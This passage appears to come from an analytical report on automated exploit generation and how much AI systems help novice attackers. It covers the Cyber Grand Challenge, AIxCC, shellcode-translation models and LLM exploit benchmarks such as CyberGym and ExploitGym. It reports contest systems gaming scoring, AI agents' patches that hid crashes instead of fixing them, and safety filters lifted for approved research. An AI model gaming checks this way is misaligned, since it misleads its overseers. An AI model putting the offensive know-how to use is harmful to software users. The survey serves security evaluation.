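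Each challenge's author had to supply a working proof for every planted flaw, so all 82 challenges were vulnerable. Together, the systems exploited 24% of them. That figure is a real success rate, unlike the fractions from the Debian study, where most bugs were not exploitable. Mechanical Phish exploited 15 challenges, the most of any system, and the next best system exploited 11.

The automatic systems mostly succeeded with the easiest kind of flaw. Eagle, one of the organisers, wrote in *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017), a message to a security mailing list, that most of the flaws found were stack overflows. Eagle counted only one legitimate proof that used heap corruption, and added that the challenges used custom heap designs that no competitor had seen. In at least five of the 20 challenge sets, the systems found an unintended flaw.

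Shoshitaishvili and colleagues blame errors in their own code for some of the failures, but they also think their approach was limited. Mechanical Phish had a list of crash types and a set of techniques for each. Like the laboratory systems that Heelan criticised, it could not go back and arrange the program's memory before triggering the bug, so it depended on its fuzzer happening to produce a crash with everything already in place.

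Mayhem won with 270,042 points and 11 or fewer successful challenge sets. The pseudonymous analyst fuzyll (2016) went through DARPA's round-by-round data and reports that Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it was receiving data too slowly.

fuzyll then calculated what a system that did nothing from the start would have scored. The answer was 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues ran their own simulation and got 255,678, also third. An idle system did well because most programs were never successfully attacked, and each of those earned it full marks for security every round. A team that replaced a program, by contrast, scored zero on it for the next round. Mechanical Phish replaced programs as soon as it had patches ready. By its builders' calculation, it would have won with 271,506 points if it had waited until it had an exploit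 for the same program.

fuzyll's figure may be too high. Some attacks may have failed only because every opponent had already patched, in which case they might have worked against an idle system, but fuzyll did not check this. fuzyll also defended the design of the contest, arguing that the strong score for doing nothing reflects how hard the problem was. Either way, a total such as 270,042 is hard to interpret without the idle score beside it. By fuzyll's figures, the winner beat doing nothing by less than 5%.

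### Mayhem against human teams

DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to play in the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacker convention held in the same week as the Cyber Grand Challenge. The tournament's organisers had copied the Challenge's format so that the winning machine could compete against people.

Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368, and the winner, Carnegie Mellon's hacking team PPP, had 113,555. Brumley, who headed the company that built Mayhem and was PPP's faculty mentor, called Mayhem's score competitive. Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days.

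The points are weaker evidence for this than they look. Mayhem scored 63% of the winner's total at DEF CON, but in the Cyber Grand Challenge, which had similar rules, a system that did nothing would have scored about 96% of the winner's total. We can't tell how many of Mayhem's 72,047 points came from hacking without knowing what an idle team would have scored at DEF CON. The days Mayhem spent ahead of some human teams are better evidence, although the simplified operating system favoured the machine.

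Mayhem finished last against some of the best hacking teams in the world, one of which included the hacker who had earned $145,000 for three browser exploits. A machine could lose to all of them and still be far better than most working programmers at exploiting this kind of program. The result places Mayhem below an elite team but doesn't show how it compares with beginners.

According to Brumley, PPP's members suspected one line of code but could not work out how to exploit it, because that required tracking an extremely complicated program state. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second. He said people were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack.

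The Mechanical Phish team had also qualified for the human tournament, and ran its machine alongside its human players. The machine monitored how team members used a program and took their inputs as starting points for its own search. More than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the machine building on these inputs. These team members were expert hackers, but the same research group later tried adding unskilled helpers.

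### What the organisers learned about measurement

Price and colleagues wanted anyone who reran a round with the same inputs to get the same scores, which was difficult even with no people involved. They had to generate all the game's random numbers from a known starting value. Elapsed time was the hardest measurement to repeat, because small network or operating system delays made a large difference to the measured times of programs that finished quickly. The organisers got stable results only after moving the whole infrastructure to a different operating system and tuning it carefully.

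The rules also let one team score by luck. A system could attack each program of each opponent up to ten times a round, with no penalty for failed attempts. When one team's system had no working attack, it guessed four bytes of the magic page at random, and one guess was right. If the page had the usual 4,096 bytes, each guess had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of being right. With six opponents, about 15 programs a round and 96 rounds, a team that guessed at every opportunity would have made around 86,000 guesses and had about an 8% chance of at least one success. A study of novices that accepts unlimited answers should either count failed attempts or use a secret too long to guess.

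Other systems deceived their opponents. One team added a fake flaw to most of its repaired programs, an obvious overflow that opponents could exploit in common analysis tools but not on the contest's hardware, where the faulty code could not run. Several systems wasted attacks on it because they had tested their exploits in a different environment. A novice working on a private copy of a target could easily make the same mistake.

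Several teams also hid back doors in their repaired programs in case opponents copied the programs, but none did. Another team's proofs scored and then put the opponent's machine into an endless loop, which slowed the other programs on it. The organisers never measured whether this affected the scores.

The organisers penalised repairs that slowed a program or increased its memory use, because they wanted systems to fix the specific flaw instead of wrapping the whole program in general protections. But many programs were so small that any repair added a large proportion to their resource use, so the organisers padded every program with a PDF document and some code that read it. Teams realised they could remove the padding and use the freed resources for general protections. Many repaired programs ended up using fewer resources than the originals.

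To prevent this sort of gaming, the organisers had kept the details of the performance measurement secret. Price and colleagues came to regret it, because some teams guessed the details wrong and designed their systems around those guesses. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues make the same complaint, arguing that secrecy makes sense when people can adapt during a contest, but an automatic system has no way to get the rules clarified. Price and colleagues recommend testing a scoring rule in advance by imagining teams that only attack, only defend or do nothing. They did this themselves, and their published example gives the idle team 2 points in the final, half the maximum. They apparently did not expect so few programs to be exploited that doing nothing would be enough for third place.

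### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA and ARPA-H, the US agency for advanced health research, held a successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final using the competition's database and the finalists' code. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each finalist had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in credits for language models.

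The organisers planted 63 flaws in the targets, which were real open-source projects in C and Java, such as the network analyser Wireshark. Most of the flaws were handmade and inspired by past vulnerabilities, so that the models could not recall the answers from their training data.

The contest accepted a weaker proof than the 2016 final did. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as something that enables a "harness-reachable crash". A harness is a small program that feeds data to a chosen part of a larger one. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit data that reliably crashed the software through one of the organisers' harnesses, and the fault had to be in the software, not the harness. The system did not have to control the crash or extract any secret.

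This definition suits software maintainers, who want to fix a crash whether or not anyone could exploit it, but it is much less informative about attacks. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, and several of those that Zhang and colleagues list only made a program run out of memory. An attacker could perhaps use such a flaw to stop a service, but would not gain any control of the machine.

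The scoring reflected the same priorities. A proof was worth at most 2 points and a patch at most 6, and both lost value as the deadline approached. The organisers also introduced a penalty for wrong submissions, which the 2016 final had lacked. They multiplied each challenge score by

**1 − (1 − r)⁴**

where r is the fraction of submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%. The rules also banned malicious patches and attempts to game the scoring.

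#### Language models and fuzzers

All seven systems still relied on fuzzing, and most used language models to improve it. A model would read a harness, infer what kind of data it took and write a short script to generate suitable starting inputs. In several systems, a model also helped when the fuzzer got stuck at a check that random changes were unlikely to satisfy.

Five systems also had model-based agents look for flaws directly by studying the code and trying to write inputs that triggered suspected bugs. These systems passed the agents' results, including failed attempts, to the fuzzer, which could sometimes turn an input that had nearly worked into one that caused a crash. Three of them also passed the fuzzer's inputs to the agents, so an agent could start from an input that had reached the suspicious code without crashing it.

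Zhang and colleagues then approximated a baseline for the automatic systems by running an ordinary parallel fuzzer, with no language model, on the planted flaws three times, for up to six hours each time. It found 34 of the 63. The competing systems together found 22 that the fuzzer had missed. Some of these needed input in a complicated format, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF with a form. Others lay behind checks that a model could interpret by reading the code. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system had a list of recent changes to the program and the information that one of them had introduced or exposed the flaw.

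The fuzzer found 30 of 40 flaws in C but only 4 of 23 in Java, so the apparent value of the language models depends heavily on the mix of targets. The organisers had also made many of the C flaws easy to find so that those challenges would test patching.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to both sides. The fuzzer ran in laboratory conditions, on harnesses that Zhang and colleagues knew could reach a flaw, while the competing systems had to divide their resources among many harnesses. But the 22 extra flaws are the combined result of seven teams, some of which had added techniques other than language models. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the models. One system is good evidence for this, because it used only language models apart from parallel fuzzing and found several flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the gain would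 probably be larger today.

#### The final counts

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Unplanted flaws found | 1 | 25 |

The semifinal counts come from DARPA (2024), and the total of 59 comes from the organisers' slides, DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. For the final, those slides listed 70 planted flaws, which gave a lower success rate of 77%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected the total to 63. That article reports 18 unplanted flaws, 11 of them patched, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who had more time to check, counted 25, 12 of them patched.

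Better systems account for only part of the rise from 37% to 86%. The two rounds also used different challenges, and by the final the organisers had adopted a standard fuzzing setup and given teams much more freedom in how they ran their systems.

Reliability decided the ranking, so, as in 2016, the final scores partly measured which systems stayed running. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points against 219.4 for second place, and built most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped working. One system produced over 1,200 proofs for a single flaw and then crashed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have placed in the top three.

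Even testing for a crash did not always give a clear result. One flaw caused a crash only the second time the program ran. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, but some systems tried theirs once and threw away valid proofs. Patches were even harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents working proofs and asked them to fix the flaws. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches that had passed every automatic check, and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

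DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task, which the slides define as one successful proof, patch, bug-report assessment or bundle of related findings. They put total spending at $359,000, of which only $82,000 went on language models. At $152 each, that total implies around 2,400 successes, so the count must include many submissions about the same flaw. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 each, although that money also paid for the patches and the unplanted flaws.

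### From expert-built machines to novices

The contests do offer one good reason to think such systems could help a novice. Once started, they found and proved flaws for hours without human help, so their owners would not have needed any skill while the systems ran.

Building Mechanical Phish took a great deal of skill. About a dozen people spent roughly three person-years on the system, which had some 100,000 lines of code and ran on 64 powerful servers that DARPA provided. It worked on programs for DECREE, which no real victim uses, so a novice who obtained a copy in 2016 would have had to adapt it to Linux or Windows before attacking real targets.

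The 2025 systems work on real software, and the rules required the teams to release them publicly. But they need a project with working build instructions and a harness for each part under test. The organisers supplied both, and Zhang and colleagues list creating harnesses automatically and handling unfamiliar build systems among the problems left for future contests. They also point out that the finalists ran on large cloud clusters with hundreds of dollars to spend on each challenge, whereas a person working alone would want something cheap that runs on one machine. A novice who used one of these systems successfully would have an input that crashes a program, but would still have most of the work of an attack to do.

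The results are therefore best read as a rough upper limit on what the tools of the time could do by themselves. Expert-built systems running without human help proved flaws in only 20 of 82 programs designed to suit them, so a beginner who only started one would probably not have done better. But this limit applies only to a beginner who adds nothing. Mechanical Phish found more at DEF CON when people gave it useful inputs, and a contest that excludes people cannot measure how much of that help a beginner could provide.

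## Neural generation of assembly code from descriptions

The earlier systems often took their shellcode from a person or an existing collection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Naples Federico II and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte set out to automate shellcode writing. They treated it as translation, with a neural network turning an English description of each step into assembly language.

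### Shellcode as translation

A translation network learns from examples, and none existed for shellcode until *Shellcode_IA32* (Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues, 2021) published 3,200 pairs of assembly snippets and English descriptions. About 90% of the code was real shellcode posted to two public databases over 20 years, and the rest came from tutorials and books. All of it was for Linux on 32-bit Intel processors. The researchers used the original programmers' comments as descriptions where there were any, and wrote the rest themselves. Most pairs match one sentence with one line of code, but 510 match one sentence with several lines, because assembly often needs several instructions for a simple operation.

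*EVIL* (Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues, 2021) describes a full system, trained on a slightly larger set of 3,715 assembly pairs. The system first removes words such as "the" and "each" from the description and replaces names and numbers with placeholders, so that the network can learn general patterns without seeing every possible number. The network translates the simplified sentence, and the system then puts the original names and numbers back. Of the two networks tested, CodeBERT more often produced code that correctly implemented the description. CodeBERT was already trained on six high-level programming languages and has 125 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

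In *Can We Generate Shellcodes via Natural Language?* (Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues, 2022), the group then tested the approach on the original 3,200 pairs. This time they kept 30 complete programs out of the training data to check whether the network produced whole programs correctly.

### What counts as a correct translation

The easiest way to score a snippet is to compare its text with the code the original programmer wrote. Exact match, the strictest comparison, requires the two texts to be identical. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. BLEU, a measure originally used for language translation, counts how many runs of consecutive words or symbols the two texts share. BLEU-4 uses runs of up to four.

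*EVIL* added two measures that do not require a snippet to match the original text. A snippet is syntactically correct if it follows the rules of assembly language, and an assembler (the program that converts assembly into machine code) can check this. It is semantically correct if it correctly implements the description, which the researchers judged by reading the code.

These measures can disagree even on trivial code. Suppose the description is "double the number in eax", where eax is a register, and the reference answer adds eax to itself.

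| Invented output | Text similarity, by edit distance | Syntactically correct | Semantically correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `add eax, eax` (the reference) | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| `add eax, ebx` | 92% | Yes | No |
| `add eax eax` | 92% | No | No |
| `shl eax, 1` | 50% | Yes | Yes |

The second line adds a different register, so the result is usually wrong. The third lacks a comma, so the assembler rejects it. The last shifts the number's bits one place to the left, which doubles it as the reference does. It is the only correct alternative, but it scores lowest on text similarity.

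### From correct lines to correct programs

The table shows the group's results for assembly code, with an older kind of network in the first column and CodeBERT in the rest. In the EVIL tests, the older network scored slightly higher than CodeBERT on BLEU-4 (85%) and syntactic correctness (90%), but lower on exact match and semantic correctness.

| | First test of the dataset, 2021 | EVIL, 2021 | Whole-program test, 2022 |
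| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-4 | 76% | 83% | 92% |
| Exact match | 51% | 46% | 90% |
| Syntactically correct snippets | not measured | 87% | 97% |
| Semantically correct snippets | not measured | 62% | 93% |
| Programs with every line correct | not measured | 1 of 20 | 16 of 30 |

The last row matters most to an attacker, because one wrong line can make shellcode useless. In the 2022 test, about 96% of the lines in an average program were correct. If errors fell at random, a program of 27 lines, which was the average length, would be entirely correct with probability

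**0.96²⁷ ≈ 0.33**

If the wrong lines had been scattered at random, about 10 of the 30 programs would have been correct. The actual number was 16 because the errors were clustered, with three programs containing 16 of the 34 wrong lines. Six other programs each failed because of a single wrong line.

Liguori and colleagues also found that 21 of the 30 programs assembled and ran, so at least five ran without doing everything the descriptions asked. They identified the 16 successes by reading each line and judging it correct, and did not report putting any of these programs into an exploit. The 2011 AEG experiments used a stricter test, running each exploit and checking for a shell.

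The jump from 1 in 20 to 16 in 30 is hard to interpret because EVIL's programs may have been harder to translate, even though the programs in the two tests were about equally long. EVIL's were decoders, which restore disguised shellcode to its original form. According to *EVIL*, most of the wrong snippets had a wrong label or variable name, or lacked parentheses, and a programmer could fix them with one edit. A beginner would first have to find the faulty line.

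### Checking the metrics against human judgement

The group later examined its measures in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2022), which compared 23 automatic metrics with the researchers' own judgement. The researchers judged 53% of the assembly snippets correct. Average scores from the metrics on the same snippets ranged from 17% to 87%.

BLEU-4 averaged 57%, close to the reviewers' overall result, but its correlation with their verdicts on individual snippets was only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It often failed to separate correct snippets from incorrect ones, partly because many assembly instructions contain too few words and symbols to form the runs of four that it compares. ROUGE-4, a related metric, gave zero to a perfect copy of a short addition instruction.

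Exact match did best on assembly, with a correlation of about 0.8. It accepted no wrong snippets but rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. The assembler accepted 72% of the wrong snippets, so a claim that a model's code "compiles" is weak evidence that the code works.

The choice of metric can also change how much a new technique seems to help. In *EVIL*, replacing names and numbers with placeholders raised CodeBERT's BLEU-4 score on assembly from 23% to 83%, while its exact-match score stayed at 45.9%.

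In *Automating the Correctness Assessment of AI-generated Code for Security Contexts*, Cotroneo, Foggia and colleagues (2023) tried to compare what the code does instead of how it looks. They used symbolic execution, the technique behind Mayhem, to check whether the generated snippet and the reference had the same effects when run from the same starting state. This method agreed with human reviewers on about 93% of snippets.

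In nearly all the disagreements, the tool rejected code that the reviewers had accepted. One description asked for one register to be saved in another, and the model swapped the two. The swap does what the description asks, but it also changes the source register, which the reference leaves unchanged. Whether that matters depends on the rest of the program, so neither the tool nor a reviewer can determine this from one line.

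### Who can write the descriptions

The stated aim of *EVIL* was to help both beginners and experienced researchers and to flatten the learning curve. None of the experiments included beginners, and the 2022 study left tests with human users to future work.

The task suggests that beginners would have struggled. Descriptions in the dataset average about nine words and symbols, and snippets about four. Liguori and colleagues concede that writing "Push the contents of eax onto the stack" takes longer than writing "push eax". Anyone who can write that sentence already knows that the value belongs on the stack, which register holds it and when to move it. The translator only saves them from remembering the notation. Liguori and colleagues compare it to a search engine for code that a developer cannot recall or is not yet confident writing.

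Descriptions that cover several lines require somewhat less of the user, and CodeBERT's output was semantically correct for 94% of them, compared with 93% for single lines. But each description still covers only a few instructions, so the user has to divide the program into the right steps and put them in order.

Liguori, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-based Generation of Software Exploits with Contextual Information*, tested models on less precise descriptions. In one example, a user asks for code to subtract 8 from a value and then to "negate the result". The model translated the first instruction correctly but produced a meaningless placeholder for the second because it failed to resolve what "the result" referred to. When descriptions left out such details, an average of about 30% of outputs across six models matched the reference exactly, with individual models ranging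 from 7% to 59%. Adding the description of the previous step improved the results significantly.

The fall from 90% to 30% exaggerates the effect of vague descriptions, because the later study trained its models on only 770 examples for this test and used a different set of snippets. The fall may also understate the difficulty for a novice, because the vague descriptions were written by three of the researchers, all with expertise in assembly and security. An expert who leaves out a register's name still knows that the step needs one, whereas a novice would be more likely to describe the outcome they wanted and leave out the steps.

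### Copying a program instead

All 30 test programs in the 2022 study came from a public database, and the study gives the web address of each, so anyone could have downloaded them. Someone using the translator would instead have had to write descriptions for a couple of dozen lines, with roughly an even chance of getting a fully correct program. In the uplift formula, p₀ for obtaining one of these programs is close to 1 for a person who can search the web, so the translator adds almost nothing and may waste their time.

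Earlier tools also worked without a generator. The 2011 AEG system opened shells with ready-made shellcode. Liguori and colleagues also describe ShellSwap, a 2017 system that could replace the shellcode in an existing exploit with different shellcode.

But adapting code to a new need is harder than copying it. *EVIL* explains that shellcode has to suit the target's operating system and processor. Many flaws also let an attacker insert only a small amount of data or exclude certain byte values, and security software looks for code it recognises. A beginner whose copied program fails for one of these reasons may see only that nothing happened. A tool that could diagnose the failure and adapt the program might provide real uplift, even if the original was free to download.

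The translation studies do not show that their systems could do this. Each test program already existed, the descriptions followed it closely, and the text-based measures gave higher scores to output that reproduced it. In the 2022 test, CodeBERT could translate programs it had not seen in training, but to adapt one, the user would still have had to know what to change and describe the change step by step. Some adaptation was already automatic. For instance, the Metasploit toolkit could re-encode machine code so that it contained only ordinary text characters.

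A better test would give two groups of novices a published program and a requirement it does not meet. Both groups would have search engines and the public databases, but only one would have the model. The researchers would run each finished program on a test machine.

### What general-purpose models changed

General-purpose language models soon came close to matching specialised translators with far fewer examples. Cotroneo and colleagues gave the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, a short set of instructions and one example. Human reviewers judged 73% of its snippets correct, compared with 78% for CodeBERT, which had been trained on 4,720 pairs.

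This mattered for novices because they no longer had to train a model. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Liguori and colleagues had left out ChatGPT because of its restrictions on malicious use and imagined an attacker who built a private code generator. Training took under four hours on two graphics cards in the 2022 study, but setting it up required technical skill.

Users also no longer had to describe the code line by line. *Good News for Script Kiddies?* (Jin, Fu and Li, 2025) assumes an attacker who has the source code of a program with a known flaw and simply asks a language model for an exploit. It notes that models often refuse such requests. A model that complies does the planning that earlier translators left to the user, and one working as an agent can also run and revise its code. The low scores of 2021 therefore do not show what a novice could get from a model today.

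### Exploits from vulnerability records

*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a task much closer to what a novice might ask for. It gave 17 models public records of known vulnerabilities and asked each to draft an exploit. Of the 68 vulnerabilities in the test set, 46 allowed an attacker to run code on a remote machine, and 22 were path traversal flaws, which expose files outside the folder a program is supposed to use.

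GPT-5.2 judged each draft by comparing it with a published exploit for the same vulnerability, awarding up to 26 points under eight criteria. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the remote-code flaws, with an average of 16.96.

| Criterion | Maximum | o3's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets the right flaw accurately | 5 | 2.99 |
| Someone else could reproduce the result | 5 | 3.31 |
| Avoids destructive side effects | 4 | 3.56 |
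| Checks and reports whether it worked | 4 | 2.79 |
| Follows a clear attack logic | 3 | 2.28 |
| Guards against unintended use | 2 | 0.15 |
| Quality of implementation | 2 | 1.06 |
| Documentation | 1 | 0.79 |

GPT-5.2 scored the drafts as text, and nobody ran them against targets, so even the reproducibility score is a model's estimate of what would happen. The criteria also suit a responsible security researcher better than an attacker. Six of the 26 points reward avoiding harm, so a careful exploit that fails could outscore a destructive one that works. Chen and colleagues leave execution to future work and think it should remain the main test of correctness, with model scoring as a supplement.

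GPT-5.2 itself came second with 16.12, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.37. GPT-5 scored 4.10, less than Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-5 refused more than 82% of requests for exploits in early tests, so its score may reflect its safeguards more than its ability. However, the researchers say they excluded rejected answers.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,500 vulnerabilities with matching exploits. Its score rose from 6.58 to 9.38 on remote code execution flaws but fell from 13.53 to 10.18 on path traversal, so the training did not make the model better at exploits in general. The researchers suspect that path traversal depends more on memorised patterns, and remote code execution on reasoning through several steps.

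The copying problem applies here too, because the judge needed a published exploit for every vulnerability in the test. A novice without a model could have downloaded the same exploit, but might not have been able to use it. Chen and colleagues found that public exploits often had incomplete logic or lacked details about how to run them, and had to clean them up before using them as training data. A model could help a novice a great deal by repairing a broken exploit, but a score for similarity to the published version cannot measure that help.

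## Benchmarks of language-model agents

In an agent benchmark, a model is given a target, some tools and a budget, and works alone. It can read files, run commands, see the results and try again. A program usually checks the outcome, and the score is the share of tasks solved. Such a check is much better evidence than another model's assessment of a draft exploit. But benchmarks differ in what they count as success, which may be a crash, a working exploit, or a hidden token that the agent should be able to get only by breaking in.

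### Reproducing a crash

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects, all from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. In the standard task (Level 1), the agent receives the source code, a copy of the unpatched program and a description of the flaw, typically about two dozen words long. It has to write an input that crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one.

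CyberGym's test is nearly the same as that of the 2008 work on patches, which defined an exploit as an input that was unsafe for the old program and safe for the new one. CyberGym's monitor is a sanitizer, a set of extra checks built into the program that stop it at the first memory error. A program that stops there can't be taken over, so an agent that passes has produced a proof of vulnerability that someone would still have to turn into an exploit.

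The best results at publication came from Claude Sonnet 4, which solved 17.9% of the tasks, and GPT-5 with extended reasoning, which solved 22.0% of a 300-task sample. Sonnet 4 solved 55% of the tasks whose reference input was under 10 bytes, but only 10% to 15% of those whose input was 100 bytes or more.

An agent using GPT-4.1 also solved more tasks when it was given more information about the flaw: 3.5% with no description, 9.4% with a description, 13.1% with the description and a record of where the program crashed, and 17.1% with all of that and the patch. Someone had already found and understood each flaw, and the standard task gives the agent some of what they learned.

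Scores then rose quickly. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, scored 83.1%. TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* reproduces part of the official leaderboard from August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Six systems that security companies and research groups had built around such models scored above 90%, led by TrendAI's own at 97.0%.

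The later scores are not fully comparable with the first ones, because Wang and colleagues' leaderboard counts a task as solved if any of an agent's attempts succeeds, and TrendAI developed its system over 60 rounds. But the rise from about 20% to over 80% for single models is far too large for extra attempts alone to explain.

Scores on the benchmark are now almost too close to the ceiling to separate the best systems. depthfirst argues that the practical ceiling is below 100%, because some failures come from mismatches between the description, the patch and the reference answer. A gain from 90% to 95% may therefore reflect tuning to the benchmark.

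Another concern is contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the flaws, patches or answers during training. Wang and colleagues compared flaws disclosed before and after the training cutoffs of four models and found no statistically significant difference. That is reassuring about the first scores, but the newest flaw in the set dates from April 2025, so later models could have seen all of them. The same research group has since published a harder benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which requires agents to discover a flaw, prove it and patch it. It uses 920 flaws from 139 projects.

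### Turning a crash into an exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) tested the next step, in which agents had to turn an input that already triggered a flaw into an exploit that ran unauthorised code. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involved ordinary programs and libraries, 185 involved Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, and 193 involved the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Agents also received the source code, a description of the flaw and a working copy of the target, but not the patch. They had two hours per task.

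To succeed, an agent had to retrieve a secret token, or flag, from a separate copy of the target. A second agent then read the first agent's work to check that it had used the intended flaw. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 58 verdicts by hand. One judging model agreed with them in all 58 cases and the other in 56.

The main test ran with the targets' standard defences switched off. The researchers then repeated each successful task with the defences on.

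| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the intended flaw | Still successful with defences on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's 157 exploits cover 17% of the tasks. As with the Debian bugs, this is not a true success rate, because nobody knows how many of these flaws are exploitable. The time limit also held the model back. In a separate run, its total rose from 127 after two hours to 204 after six, and it was still finding new exploits at the end. Opus 4.6 found only one more exploit after the first two hours.

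The second and third columns differ because agents often exploited an easier flaw than the one they were given. Some found a more useful flaw nearby. A few gave up on the original flaw and searched for another, occasionally by writing a fuzzer. Wang and colleagues count only the intended flaw as success, which makes sense for a defender who wants to know how serious that flaw is. An attacker could use any of them, so the number of flags is more relevant to uplift. But that number may overstate how much the models help, since old software often has other known flaws for which a person could download an exploit.

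The researchers obtained all these results through programmes that turn off the developers' safety filters for approved security work. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. The filters blocked it before it had used any tools in 88% of cases, and in the rest it did not get beyond initial exploration.

GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, including failures. Dividing its total cost by its 120 successes gives roughly $260 per exploit. Mayhem's figure of $21 was calculated the same way, but its exploits targeted small Linux utilities, whereas GPT-5.5's successes included 27 in a browser engine and 22 in the kernel. The earlier solver-based systems did not attempt either.

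### The gap between finding and exploiting

Agents fail at exploitation much more often than at finding flaws. In *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama tested two models on 28 exploitation challenges from 11 capture-the-flag contests held between September 2025 and March 2026, after both models' training cutoffs. Each agent had up to three one-hour attempts per challenge, and two experienced exploit writers read the logs of the failures to find where the agents got stuck.

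| | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found the flaw | 27 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Triggered it | 26 | 26 |
| Learned where things were in memory | 15 | 18 |
| Captured the flag | 11 (39%) | 16 (57%) |

Most failures came at the third row. When memory is shuffled, an exploit usually has to make the program reveal an address before it can do anything useful. Agents often skipped this step and tried to use the flaw to take over the program directly. In one case, Codex controlled which instruction the program would run next but had no valid address to send it to, so the program crashed. That control would have been most of what a system needed to score in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, where memory was not shuffled.

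The older systems also found far more flaws than they exploited. Their gap on Debian is not directly comparable with the agents' gap, because most of the Debian bugs were not exploitable, while every contest challenge was exploitable. But the two gaps have a related cause. Heelan had criticised the older systems for trying to turn a crashing input into an exploit in one step, and the agents that skipped the address stage made a similar mistake.

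An agent can recover from a failed attempt, whereas a solver whose formula leaves out necessary information gains nothing from a record of its failure. When Fujiwara and colleagues gave the agents two hours instead of one on the unsolved challenges, the totals rose to 16 and 23 of 28 challenges solved. They also gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts at eight of the hardest challenges, and success per attempt rose from 2% to 26%.

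In one *ExploitGym* case, GPT-5.4 built a complete exploit in stages, which is how Heelan says human exploit writers work. It started with a five-line input that crashed only a debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error in the normal one. It worked out why, found a different way to trigger the flaw, used that to read memory and eventually gained control of the program. The finished exploit was 229 lines long and took 71 minutes and $15.80 to produce. It failed once Wang and colleagues turned the defences back on.

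### Heelan's tests

Heelan once expected automatic exploit generation to rely on partial exploits that different tools or a person would complete. By January 2026, Heelan was testing general-purpose models that did the whole task by themselves.

Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents had to exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, so they had no published exploit to copy. Heelan set six tasks with various modern defences switched on and different goals, such as opening a shell or writing a file. Together the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 completed all six tasks, and Opus 4.5 completed four.

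Most tasks took less than an hour. Heelan allowed 30 million tokens per run (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write), which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 solved the hardest task in just over three hours for about $50, or closer to $150 including the other runs Heelan had going in parallel. That task combined shuffled memory with many other protections, and GPT-5.2 found a way around them that was new to Heelan.

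Heelan concluded that exploit writing is becoming an industrial process. Soon, the limit on a state or criminal group's exploit writing may be how many tokens it can process, instead of how many hackers it employs. Using more tokens lets an agent search more possibilities, because it can practise on a private copy of the target and a program can check the result within seconds. The models were still making progress when Heelan's budget ran out.

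The argument is weaker for the rest of an operation. An agent moving through someone else's network can't try everything, because one wrong move may alert the defenders and end the attack. Heelan thought the experiments provided less information about those tasks. QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and the agents used known gaps in the defences but found no new, general way to break them.

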